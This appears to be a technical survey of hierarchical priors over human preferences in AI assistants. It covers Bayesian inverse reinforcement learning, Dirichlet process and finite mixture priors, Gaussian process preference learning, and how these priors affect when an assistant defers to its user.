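# Hierarchical priors over human preferences: how they shape inference and deference in AI assistants

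## Inferring what a person wants, and learning from other people's choices

A hierarchical prior over human preferences lets an AI system use what it has learned about many people to infer what one person wants. A program that recommends films, plans journeys or answers questions rarely has a full statement of its user's wishes, so it must infer them from the user's choices. When it has seen only a few choices, the inference rests mostly on the system's prior, which is the probability it assigned to each possibility before it observed this user. The shape of a hierarchical prior is itself uncertain, and the system learns it from previous users, whereas a fixed prior stays the same however many people the system serves.

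Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study the problem with a tutoring chatbot that can answer in six styles, including rigorous proof, worked examples and a terse cheat sheet. A student asks 24 questions and picks between two answers to each. The chatbot is never told what the student prefers. A language model plays the students, which lets the researchers measure how well the chatbot did. Their method uses patterns from finished sessions to form a starting guess about each new student's preferences.

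### Reward functions and noisy choices

A system that reasons about what a person wants usually represents those wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for those the person likes better. The system's principal is the person or group whose preferences it should serve.

Writing a reward function by hand is difficult. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into motorway traffic. A designer might award a point to any manoeuvre that narrows the speed difference between two cars near the junction, and deduct a point for widening it. But a safe merge also needs a decent gap in front and behind, and each such refinement means more tuning. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from recordings of drivers' behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains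 it.

People slip, get distracted and misread the options, so the system also needs a choice model: the probability of each choice, given a reward function. The standard one treats people as noisily rational. They choose better options more often, but not always. If option $j$ has reward $R_j$, then

$$P(\text{choose } j) = \frac{e^{\beta R_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta R_k}}.$$

This is the softmax formula, where $\beta$ sets how reliably a person chooses the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they are equally likely to pick any option, whatever its reward, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the best one almost every time. With two options, the probabilities depend only on $\beta$ times the gap in reward, and a person picks the better option 80% of the time when that product is about 1.39. Economists call this the multinomial logit model. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) derives it by assuming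 that a person compares the options' true values plus some random error on each.

Researchers use the formula more because it is convenient than because people have been found to choose this way. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, called such forms "rather awkward and hard to justify" and proposed instead a prior on how close to optimal the observed behaviour is. Softmax has remained the usual choice, though, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model.

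### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An expert who keeps taking that action might prize any of the three. Instead of forcing a single answer, they proposed to keep a probability for every candidate:

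$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\; P(R).$$

The left side is the posterior, the belief after seeing the behaviour. The right side contains the choice model and the prior. For actions with lasting consequences, the softmax uses the total reward a person can expect if they take the action and act well from then on, with later rewards discounted.

Ramachandran and Amir suggested several priors over rewards. A uniform prior is suitable when the designer knows nothing about the rewards. If most states carry little reward, the designer can use a bell curve or a sharper peak around zero. For planning problems, where a few goal states carry nearly all the reward, they used a curve with peaks at both ends. In each case the designer chooses the prior, and it stays fixed.

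They also proved that when a system is still uncertain about the reward function, the plan with the lowest expected loss is the one that would be best if the true reward function were the probability-weighted average of the candidates. This holds because the value of any fixed plan is a linear function of the rewards, so its average value across the candidates equals its value under the average reward function. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), Choi and Kim object that the average can include so many poor candidates that the resulting plan contradicts what the expert actually did, and they prefer the single most probable reward function. Their objection is fair if the aim is to explain the expert, but the theorem still applies if the aim is to act well on average under uncertainty.

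*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot receive exactly the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that the human sees at the start and the robot does not, though both know the distribution it came from. Both therefore gain when the human teaches the robot about $\theta$ and the robot learns. In the paper's example, $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples, and would do so only if $\theta$ were below one third. A robot that began with a uniform prior now believes $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and one third, and acts as though it were the average, one sixth.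 Ninety staples are then worth 75 and the even split is worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal" problems, and notes that most earlier studies used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the game to several humans whose payoffs may differ widely. The 2016 definition takes the distribution of $\theta$ as given. A machine would have to get that distribution from somewhere, and other people's choices are the obvious source.

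### The levels of a hierarchical prior

A hierarchical prior has four levels, each of which generates the one below:

1. the hyperprior, a distribution over the ways in which preferences might vary across the population;
2. the population distribution, which is one of those ways;
3. one principal's reward function, a single draw from the population distribution;
4. that principal's behaviour, which the choice model ties to the reward function.

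In symbols, with $\eta$ for the hyperprior, $\psi$ for the population distribution and $D_i$ for what principal $i$ does:

$$\psi \sim \eta, \qquad R_i \sim \psi, \qquad D_i \sim P(\,\cdot \mid R_i).$$

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf applied this structure to inverse reinforcement learning. Their "principals" can be different people doing the same task or one demonstrator doing different tasks, and the same mathematics covers both cases. They distinguish their approach from a common shortcut, empirical Bayes, which picks the best-fitting $\psi$ and then treats it as certain. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still uses the same three lines, with a Dirichlet process at the top, under which people fall into an unknown number of types.

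Inference runs both up and down the levels. The system learns about individual people from their behaviour, learns about the population from those people, and uses what it has learned about the population to make a better guess about somebody new. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain the effect with bags of marbles. A learner who starts out unsure how bags vary examines 20 bags and finds ten all white and ten all black. The learner infers that each bag holds a single colour, so after drawing one black marble from a new bag, it concludes that the bag is almost certainly all black. If the 20 bags had been mixed, with about a quarter of the marbles black, the same black marble would have been weak evidence about the rest of the new bag. When Kemp and colleagues fixed the upper level in advance, the model drew the same conclusion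 about the new bag in both cases, because nothing in the first 20 bags could affect its inference about the next.

Here, users correspond to the bags and their choices to the marbles. From other people's histories, a system can learn what most people like and how strongly one of a person's choices predicts the rest.

### A worked example: short answers

Suppose every user of an assistant prefers either short answers or long ones, and the share $p$ who prefer short ones is unknown. The hyperprior is uniform, so every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The assistant has served ten users long enough to determine their preferences, and eight of them preferred short answers. By Bayes' rule, the updated distribution over $p$ is proportional to $p^8(1-p)^2$. Its mean is $9/12 = 0.75$, which is the prior probability that the eleventh user prefers short answers.

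The eleventh user now picks a short answer over a long one. Users get this sort of choice right 80% of the time, so the probability that this user really prefers short answers becomes

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.8}{0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.60}{0.65} \approx 0.92.$$

An assistant with a fixed 50:50 prior would have reached a probability of only 0.80. In odds, the ten earlier users' choices contribute 3 to 1, slightly less than the 4 to 1 from a single choice by the new user.

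But the hierarchical prior makes it harder for users with minority tastes to show what they want. If the eleventh user picks the long answer instead, the fixed prior gives an 80% chance that the user wants a long answer, while the hierarchical prior gives 57%.

The choice model also matters at every level. Suppose the assistant had seen just one noisy choice from each of the ten earlier users, and eight of the choices were again for short answers. The estimate for the next user would then be about 0.80, higher than before, because even if everybody preferred short answers, a 20% error rate would produce an average of eight short choices out of ten.

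### Uncertainty about the population and uncertainty about the person

An assistant can be unsure what share of users prefers short answers and whether its current user does. Data reduce these two uncertainties at quite different rates. After 1,000 users, 800 of whom preferred short answers, the assistant knows the share to within a percentage point or two, but the odds that the next user prefers them are still about 80:20. Long experience with one user who prefers short answers removes the uncertainty about that user, but it raises the expected share only from one half to two thirds.

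*Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits* (2025) explicitly separates learning about the population from learning about each user. Everyone's history updates a distribution over models of the population, and each user's own history then narrows the prediction for that user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) makes a similar separation. Its system learns offline how preferences correlate across the population, then updates its belief about one user as that user answers questions.

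Arcanjo and colleagues asked a language model how a given person would trade one thing against another, for instance how much a Swiss commuter would pay to save an hour of travel, and turned the reply into a prior for a system that had no earlier users. On seven sets of choice data, the prior was about as useful as data from 6 to 40 surveyed people, as measured by log-loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Leaving out every detail about the individual barely worsened the score on most of the datasets. This suggests that the language model mostly supplied knowledge of the population, and that learning an individual's preferences still required observing that person's choices.

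### When the hierarchy makes no difference

Take away the ten earlier users. The assistant has its uniform hyperprior, one user and one decision. For that user, the probability of any reward function is the average over all the population distributions the hyperprior allows:

$$P(R) = \int P(R \mid \psi)\, \eta(\psi)\, d\psi.$$

In the example this average is 0.50, and one short choice raises it to 0.80, as with the fixed 50:50 prior. The upper level makes no difference because the user's choice depends only on the user's own reward function. Since their posteriors are equal, the two assistants calculate the same expected reward for each action and so act alike. This holds however many choices the user makes, provided the assistant serves nobody else.

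Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argued that a first-order probability must equal the expectation of the second-order one, and that decisions use the first-order probability. Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, went further and argued that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to the model that produced them. Hierarchical priors are still useful because they link people. Under the uniform hyperprior, learning that one user likes short answers makes it likelier that the next one does. With a separate 50:50 prior for each user, the probability for the next user would stay at 50:50 even after eight out of ten users had preferred short answers.

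A hierarchical prior can also matter before any data arrive, if one decision covers many people. Suppose an assistant must send short answers to ten new users. Under either prior, the expected number of pleased users is five. But the chance that all ten will be displeased is 1 in 1,024 with separate 50:50 priors and 1 in 11 with the uniform hyperprior. This difference matters if the designer wants to avoid displeasing everyone at once, rather than only to maximize total satisfaction. When the assistant makes a single decision for a single principal, the hierarchy matters only through what the assistant has learned from other people or other tasks.

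A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and its settings determine how far a preference about one situation carries over to similar ones. If those settings are fixed, it is an ordinary prior that starts afresh with every person. By the same test, it is hierarchical if the settings are also uncertain, and what the system learns about one person then helps it infer what others want if they share those unknown settings. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method of this kind that learns the settings from a group of related tasks. Pooling dissimilar tasks could make the results worse, so its designers added a Dirichlet process to sort the tasks into classes.

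### Support and deference

An assistant cannot learn anything its prior rules out, whether or not the prior is hierarchical. The possibilities a prior leaves open are called its support. In the example, the prior assumes that every user prefers either short answers or long ones. A user who wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to everything else is outside the support, so the assistant will never infer that preference, however many choices it observes. The upper levels of a hierarchical prior also have a support. If the hyperprior caps the share of short-answer users at one half, the assistant will never infer that the share is 80%, even after observing a million users.

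Deference means letting the principal decide when the system could have acted alone. It ranges from asking a question to allowing the principal to switch the system off, which is the case modeled by the "off-switch game". Suppose a wrong guess about answer length carries a loss of 1, and asking a question that settles it carries a loss of 0.1. After seeing the user choose a short answer once, the assistant with the fixed prior has an expected loss of 0.20 from guessing, so it asks. The assistant with the hierarchical prior has seen the same choice, but its expected loss is 0.08, so it goes ahead without asking. Skipping the question is sensible if this eleventh user resembles the first ten, but otherwise the assistant has stopped asking because of other people's preferences.

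Four kinds of evidence bear on how often these inferences go wrong. Theorems establish what follows from a given prior and choice model, regardless of who the users are. In simulations, the researcher specifies the true reward function and can check whether the system found it, but the simulated people usually follow the same choice model that the system assumes. Experiments involve real people, who may not follow that model, but the samples are small and the tasks simple. Large datasets of purchases, trips and chatbot ratings cover far more people but record only their choices, so researchers have to guess their true preferences.

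## What Dirichlet process and finite mixture priors assume

In the short-answer example, the assistant knew from the start that its users came in two types and what each type wanted. Designers rarely know that much, but two common priors let a system learn the types from its principals' behaviour. With a finite mixture, the number of types is fixed, and the system learns each type's reward function and share of the population. With a Dirichlet process, the system also learns the number of types, so after serving 20 people it can still conclude that the 21st is unlike all of them.

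### The base distribution and the concentration parameter

Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, introduced the Dirichlet process as a prior that covers a very wide range of distributions and still lets statisticians calculate the posterior. It has two settings. The base distribution $G_0$ supplies the reward function of each new type, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$, a positive number, sets how readily new types appear. The population distribution $\psi$ follows a Dirichlet process if, however one divides the possible reward functions into regions $A_1, \dots, A_r$, the shares of the population in those regions follow

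$$(\psi(A_1), \dots, \psi(A_r)) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0(A_1), \dots, \alpha G_0(A_r)).$$

The Dirichlet distribution on the right is a standard distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. The share of a region $A$ has mean $G_0(A)$ and variance $G_0(A)(1 - G_0(A))/(\alpha + 1)$, so a large $\alpha$ keeps the population close to the base distribution.

The short-answer example is a small Dirichlet process. Let $G_0$ give probability one half to "prefers short answers" and one half to "prefers long ones", and set $\alpha = 2$. The two shares follow a Dirichlet(1, 1) distribution, which is the uniform hyperprior of the example. Ferguson proved that each observed principal adds one to the parameter for their preference. Eight users who prefer short answers and two who prefer long ones give Dirichlet(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75, as before. So $\alpha$ acts like a number of imaginary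 earlier principals, divided according to $G_0$.

### The Chinese restaurant rule

Usually $G_0$ is smooth, which means that two separate draws from it never coincide. Suppose $M$ principals have fallen into types, with $n_k$ of them in type $k$. For the next principal,

$$P(\text{new type}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + M}, \qquad P(\text{type } k) = \frac{n_k}{\alpha + M}.$$

Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process. In a restaurant with endless tables, each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people at it, or starts a new table with probability proportional to $\alpha$. Blackwell and MacQueen (1973), in *Ferguson Distributions Via Polya Urn Schemes*, reached the same rule with an urn from which one repeatedly draws a coloured ball and returns it with another of the same colour. They proved that the proportions of colours converge to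 a draw from Ferguson's process. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, applied the rule to inferring preferences, with reward functions as the tables and recordings of behaviour as the customers.

The $i$-th principal starts a new type with probability $\alpha/(\alpha + i - 1)$, whatever the earlier principals did, so adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of types. For two values of $\alpha$ the rule gives:

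| | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two principals share a type | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Expected number of types among 20 principals | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Chance that the 21st principal has a new type | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Expected number of types among 1,000 principals | 7.5 | 27 |

The expected number of types grows with the logarithm of $M$, so fifty times as many principals bring only two or three times as many types. *Dirichlet Process*, an encyclopedia entry by Teh, links this slow growth to a "rich-gets-richer" effect, in which a type with more members is more likely to gain the next one. If the 20 principals fell into types of 12, 5 and 3, then with $\alpha = 1$ the 21st would join the largest type with probability 0.57 and the smallest with probability 0.14. This effect doesn't require users to influence each other. The order in which principals arrive doesn't affect the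 probability of any grouping, and a newcomer is more likely to join the type with 12 members only because that type is probably common in the population.

The prior does assume, though, that populations consist of a few large types and a tail of small ones. It gives very low probability to a population of 200 equally common types, and with $\alpha = 1$ the system would need a lot of evidence from each person before it stopped merging those types.

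### Identical preferences within a type

Ferguson showed that a draw from a Dirichlet process is discrete with probability one, and Teh points out that this holds even if the base distribution $G_0$ is smooth. The prior therefore assumes that people of the same type have exactly the same reward function. Ferguson gave an example of how strong this assumption is. Suppose a statistician tests whether some numbers between 0 and 1 come from a uniform distribution, and uses a Dirichlet process with a uniform base distribution as the alternative. The only sensible test then rejects uniformity if and only if two of the numbers are exactly equal, no matter how closely the numbers cluster.

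A system that infers preferences observes people's noisy choices rather than their reward functions, which softens the effect. Take three commuters who would pay 18, 20 and 22 francs to save an hour. After a handful of choices from each, the system will probably put them in one type worth about 20 francs and treat their differences as mistakes. After thousands of choices from each, it will split them into three types. If preferences vary smoothly across the population, the types are a convenient approximation, and the number the system finds depends on how much data it has. Antoniak (1974), in *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems*, thought that in many applications this discreteness does no more harm than the discreteness of any finite sample. That seems right for predicting the average user, but the commuter who would pay 18 francs gets the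 wrong advice until the system separates the types.

Exact sharing also affects what a system can learn about the base distribution $G_0$ when the designer is unsure of it. In one of Antoniak's examples, a statistician estimates the centre of $G_0$ from two draws. Both inform the estimate if they differ, but if they are equal, the second is almost certainly a copy of the first and adds nothing. By the same reasoning, twelve users of a single type are one piece of evidence about what new types will be like.

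### What the base distribution rules out

Ferguson proved that if $G_0$ gives a region of reward functions probability zero, then the population's share in that region is zero with probability one. Draws from the process can still come as close as one likes to any population distribution whose support lies inside that of $G_0$. This includes smooth distributions, which a discrete distribution can approximate with many types that each hold a small share of the population.

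Choi and Kim's base distribution draws a weight for each feature of a situation from a bell curve, so every combination of weights is possible. In their simulated motorway, the six features record whether the car has collided, which of three lanes it is in and which of two speeds it is doing. No combination of weights on these features can express the preferences of a driver who cares mostly about the gap to the car behind. Raising $\alpha$ would not help, because new types would be more frequent but would still come from the same base distribution, $G_0$.

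### Fixing the number of types in advance

A finite mixture can use the same base distribution with only $K$ types. In the version that Teh describes, the types' shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha/K$ for each type. If $K_+$ of the types already have members, the chance that the next principal belongs to an unused one is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + M}\left(1 - \frac{K_+}{K}\right).$$

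With 100 types available and three in use, the probability that a newcomer belongs to an unused type is almost the same as under a Dirichlet process, which is the limit as the number of available types, $K$, goes to infinity. If only three types are available and all are in use, that probability is zero, so the system has to fit every newcomer into one of the three.

Suppose the 20 principals again fall into types of 12, 5 and 3. A newcomer answers ten questions, each with two options, and people pick the option they prefer 80% of the time. The newcomer's answers agree with the largest type on three questions and with each of the other two types on one. All three types predict these answers badly, but the largest type predicts them best, and a finite mixture with $K = 3$ gives that type a probability of 96%. A Dirichlet process with $\alpha = 1$ also allows for a new type. If its base distribution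 treats the ten preferences as independent coin flips, a newly drawn reward function gives the ten answers a probability of 1 in 1,024, about 150 times as high as the largest type does. This raises the probability that the newcomer belongs to a new type from 5% to 92%.

So the finite mixture assigns nearly all its probability to one type even when every type fits the person poorly, because it compares the types only with one another. The Dirichlet process allows for a new type, but gives it less prior probability as the number of earlier principals grows. With 1,000 earlier principals in the same proportions, the same ten answers would leave a new type with a probability of just 19%. Whether the system should then defer by asking or go ahead and act depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as on $\alpha$.

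Assuming a small, fixed number of types is reasonable when the designer has seen the whole range of behaviour. For *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) visited a shed where workers sort onions on a conveyor belt, and saw them commonly use two techniques: picking onions up to inspect them, and rolling them over to expose more of the surface. As long as nobody used a third technique, a mixture of two reward functions could explain the workers' behaviour accurately, which a single reward function could not.

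Designers who are less sure how many types they need can set $K$ much higher than they expect to use, so that most types stay empty. According to *CliPS* (2026), which reviews ways to group data with mixture models, earlier work found that this gives results similar to a Dirichlet process once the two priors match. In practice, the choice between them matters less than whether the model still has spare types when an unusual person arrives.

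### A Dirichlet prior on a single reward function

Some papers use "Dirichlet" for a different assumption. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf treat a person's reward function as a total of 1 divided among the possible states, and they put a Dirichlet prior on that division when the number of states is finite. With three states, one person's reward function might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). These numbers are a single person's rewards, whereas the numbers that add up to 1 in a Dirichlet process over reward functions are the shares of the population that belong to each type.

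A Dirichlet prior on one reward function rules out negative rewards, and a higher reward in one state leaves less for the others. Its advantage, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf note, is that it cleanly separates the reward function from the parameter for how reliably a person chooses, because the rewards can't all grow together. It does not sort people into types, and two people drawn from it will almost surely have different reward functions. A Dirichlet process forces some people to share a reward function but restricts that function only to the support of $G_0$. A designer could use both, with the Dirichlet prior over states as the base distribution.

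### Why the number of types can come out too high

The posterior can be wrong about how many types a population contains. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows this in the simplest case, where all the data come from one normal distribution and the model uses normal distributions of exactly the right width. The equivalent for preferences is a population in which every user has the same taste for short answers and the assistant gets one noisy measurement of it from each. With any fixed $\alpha$, the posterior probability that there is just one type goes to zero as the number of users grows.

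The reason is how much probability the prior gives to small splits. With $\alpha = 1$, the prior probability that all $n$ users form a single type is $1/n$. The probability that all but one do is slightly higher, at $1/(n-1)$, because any of the $n$ users could be the odd one out. The data do little to correct this, since giving one user a separate type reduces the fit by a factor of at most about 1.4, however many users there are. These splits alone keep the probability of a single type below about 0.74 as the number of users grows. Miller and Harrison then added the splits that set aside two users, three users and so on. Their contributions shrink in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but the sum of this series grows without limit, so the probability of a single type goes to zero.

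*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extended the failure to a wide range of models, although in general it proves only that the posterior does not settle on the true number of components. These models include essentially all discrete families of data, which matters here because a choice from a list of options is discrete.

This probably does little harm to an assistant that only needs good predictions. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (2026) shows that, under a fixed $\alpha$, the posterior has one large group for each true type, plus surplus groups whose number grows with the logarithm of the sample size but whose combined share of the population shrinks to zero. The paper attributes the inconsistency to the number of groups being a peculiar summary of an otherwise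 accurate grouping. The assistant does serve the few users in the surplus groups less well, because it stops drawing on other people's choices when it infers theirs. The greater danger is that a designer will report the number of groups as the number of kinds of people.

### A prior on the concentration parameter

Under a fixed $\alpha$, the chance of a new type depends only on how many principals the system has served. After 20 principals and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 0.05, whether those 20 fell into two types or fifteen. Yet a population that keeps producing new types ought to make the next one likelier. One more level of hierarchy, a prior on $\alpha$ itself, has that effect. Antoniak showed that when $G_0$ is smooth, the number of types so far carries all the information about $\alpha$ that the grouping holds. The probability of seeing $k$ types among $M$ principals is proportional to

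$$\frac{\alpha^k}{\alpha(\alpha+1)\cdots(\alpha+M-1)}.$$

Suppose the designer considers $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 5$ equally likely. If 20 principals fall into three types, the odds favour $\alpha = 1$ by 85 to 1, and the chance that the next principal has a new type is 0.05. If they fall into eight types, the odds favour $\alpha = 5$ by 37 to 1, and the chance of a new type is almost 0.20. The system has learned from its first 20 principals how varied people are, much as Kemp and colleagues' learner discovered from 20 bags of marbles how uniform each bag was.

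Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that this extra level, a prior on $\alpha$, can also correct the inferred number of types. They split the ratio of the posterior probability of a surplus number of types, $s$, to that of the true number, $t$, into two factors. The first depends on the data but not on $\alpha$. The second is $\alpha^{s-t}$ when $\alpha$ is fixed, so its penalty on surplus types doesn't grow with more data. With a prior on $\alpha$, the second factor becomes the average of $\alpha^{s-t}$ given that there are $t$ types. Seeing only a few types among many people is evidence that $\alpha$ is small, so this average keeps falling as more people are observed. In the cases they studied, it falls fast enough for the posterior to converge on the true number, while a fixed $\alpha$ still fails on the same data.

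Their theorem requires the prior on $\alpha$ to have a density that behaves like a power of $\alpha$ near zero and doesn't put too much weight on large values. A uniform prior between zero and any upper limit qualifies. The model must describe the noise exactly, the noise must have a bounded range, and the types must be so far apart that their data never overlap. Even under these conditions, the correction is slow. The factor that penalizes one surplus type shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of people, so going from a thousand people to a million only about halves it.

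Adding a level does not work for every model that sorts things into groups. *Consistent Bayesian Spatial Domain Partitioning Using Predictive Spanning Tree Methods* (2025) applies the same step to a model that divides space into regions. A fixed prior on the corresponding parameter produces a factor that does not change with the amount of data, so it cannot offset the data's tendency to favour too many regions. The designer has to make the parameter shrink as the amount of data grows. In a Dirichlet process, the extra level helps because of how inferences about $\alpha$ and the number of types affect each other.

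### Applying the theorems to real people

These theorems assume that a population consists of a few types and work out what a given method would infer about it, so they can't show that people come in types at all. The negative results are still useful in practice, because if a method miscounts the types when all its assumptions are true, its count deserves little trust when some are false. The positive results apply less easily, because their guarantees hold only under the conditions they assume.

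Noisily rational choice violates the conditions of Ascolani and colleagues' theorem. A user who prefers short answers will sometimes pick a long one, so the data from different types always overlap. Their proof also concerns continuous measurements, whereas choices are discrete. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a prior on $\alpha$ helps with choice data. Such a prior may well help, and they suggest that its benefits could extend beyond the cases they proved.

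An imperfect choice model is a more serious problem. Miller and Harrison's 2013 example paper recommended a different remedy for overcounting, a finite mixture with a prior on the number of types. This finds the true number under general conditions if the model is correct. But *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proved that with even the slightest error in the assumed form of each type's data, the posterior probability of any particular finite number goes to zero as data accumulate. The model keeps adding types to compensate for the error. Ascolani and colleagues expect the same to happen with their own method. If some users tend to pick whichever answer comes first, for instance, a system whose choice model omits this habit could classify them as a separate type with different preferences.

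*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) uses the example of electrical recordings from several neurons at once, where a true number of sources exists even if the form of each source's signal is uncertain. Nobody has established that human preferences have a true number of components. The theorems also describe the limit of infinite data, and an assistant may have only a few dozen principals to learn from. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) suggests that with a sample of that size, the choice of $\alpha$ may matter more than the inconsistency.

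## What Gaussian process priors assume

A Gaussian process prior describes how one person's reward function varies across situations, whereas Dirichlet processes and finite mixtures describe how reward functions differ between people. It assumes that similar situations have similar rewards, and it fixes in advance how quickly the similarity in rewards decreases as situations become less alike. If a user likes a 100-word answer, an assistant can use the prior to guess how much the same user will like one of 120 words or 1,000.

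### Mean function, kernel and length scale

A reward function $R$ follows a Gaussian process if its values at any finite set of situations are jointly normal. The designer specifies two things. The mean function $m(x)$ is the reward expected in situation $x$ before any data, and most designers set it to zero everywhere. The kernel $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the rewards of two situations. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

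$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|x - x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $x$ is a list of numbers that describe the situation, such as an answer's length and reading level. The variance $s^2$ sets how far rewards stray from the mean. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance one has to move before the reward can change much.

Suppose a person gives noisy ratings $\mathbf{y}$ to several situations, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\mathbf{K}$ hold the kernel values between every pair of rated situations, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ those between a new situation $x_*$ and each rated one. With a mean function of zero, the reward at $x_*$ is normal, with

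$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}_*^\top(\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*, x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top(\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the ratings. The variance is the prior variance minus the amount by which the ratings reduce uncertainty about $x_*$. *Regression*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Rasmussen and Williams, points out that the variance depends only on which points the person rated, not on the ratings they gave. Two ratings that contradict the system's expectations therefore leave it as confident as two ratings at the same points that confirm them.

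### How far one rating carries

Take $s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, and suppose the person gives one situation a rating of 1. At distance $d$ the formulas reduce to a mean of $k(d)/1.1$ and a variance of $1 - k(d)^2/1.1$:

| | Mean and variance at distance 1 | Mean and variance at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell = 1$ | 0.55 and 0.67 | 0.01 and 1.00 |
| $\ell = 3$ | 0.86 and 0.19 | 0.55 and 0.67 |
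| $\ell = 10$ | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.87 and 0.17 |

With a length scale of 1, the system has learned almost nothing about a situation three units away, and its variance there is nearly the prior variance. With a length scale of 10, it is fairly sure that the person will like that situation too. If the person's tastes really vary on a scale of 1, the distant reward is negative about half the time, but the system with a length scale of 10 puts the chance below 2%, so an assistant that asks only when it is unsure would not ask about this situation.

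A wrong length scale also distorts how the system interprets mistakes. The textbook chapter generates data with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then refits the noise under other length scales. At $\ell = 3$ the fitted noise rises to 0.89, because the function varies too slowly to follow the data and the remaining variation is treated as noise. At $\ell = 0.3$ it falls to 0.00005, and the function bends sharply to pass through nearby points that differ only by chance. When inferring preferences, a system with too long a length scale would attribute a real change of taste to carelessness, while one with too short a length scale would treat slips as real preferences.

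### From ratings to choices

People find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a number on either. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, joined the Gaussian process prior to choices between pairs. They assumed that a person adds a normal error of variance $\sigma^2$ to the reward of each option and picks whichever comes out higher, so that

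$$P(v \text{ preferred to } u) = \Phi\left(\frac{R(v) - R(u)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the probit model. Errors with a Gumbel distribution give the softmax formula instead, which for two options is a logistic curve of much the same shape.

The kernel now also determines which comparisons are worth making. With $\ell = 1$, $s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the model predicts that a person who has chosen between two options three units apart will repeat the choice 86% of the time. For options 0.1 apart it predicts 52%, so the system learns almost nothing from that choice.

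The posterior stays normal when the data are ratings with normal noise, but not when they are choices. Before any data, the gap $R(v) - R(u)$ has a normal distribution centered at zero. After a choice, Bayes' rule multiplies this distribution by the S-shaped curve $\Phi$, which shrinks one side more than the other and so makes it skewed. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) describes the exact posterior under the probit model as a skew Gaussian process, from which a computer can draw samples. With most other choice models, including the logistic one, the posterior has no closed form.

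Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable reward values and puts a normal distribution there, with a spread that matches the curvature of the posterior at its peak. They proved that the search for the peak is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. The predicted probability that the person prefers option $r$ to option $s$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_r - \mu_s}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + \operatorname{Var}(R(r) - R(s))}}\right),$$

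where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are the approximate posterior means. Uncertainty about the rewards enlarges the denominator and pulls the prediction towards 50:50. Their convexity result has a less welcome consequence. Under fixed kernel settings, the approximate variance of a reward can never exceed its prior value, however erratic the person's choices turn out to be.

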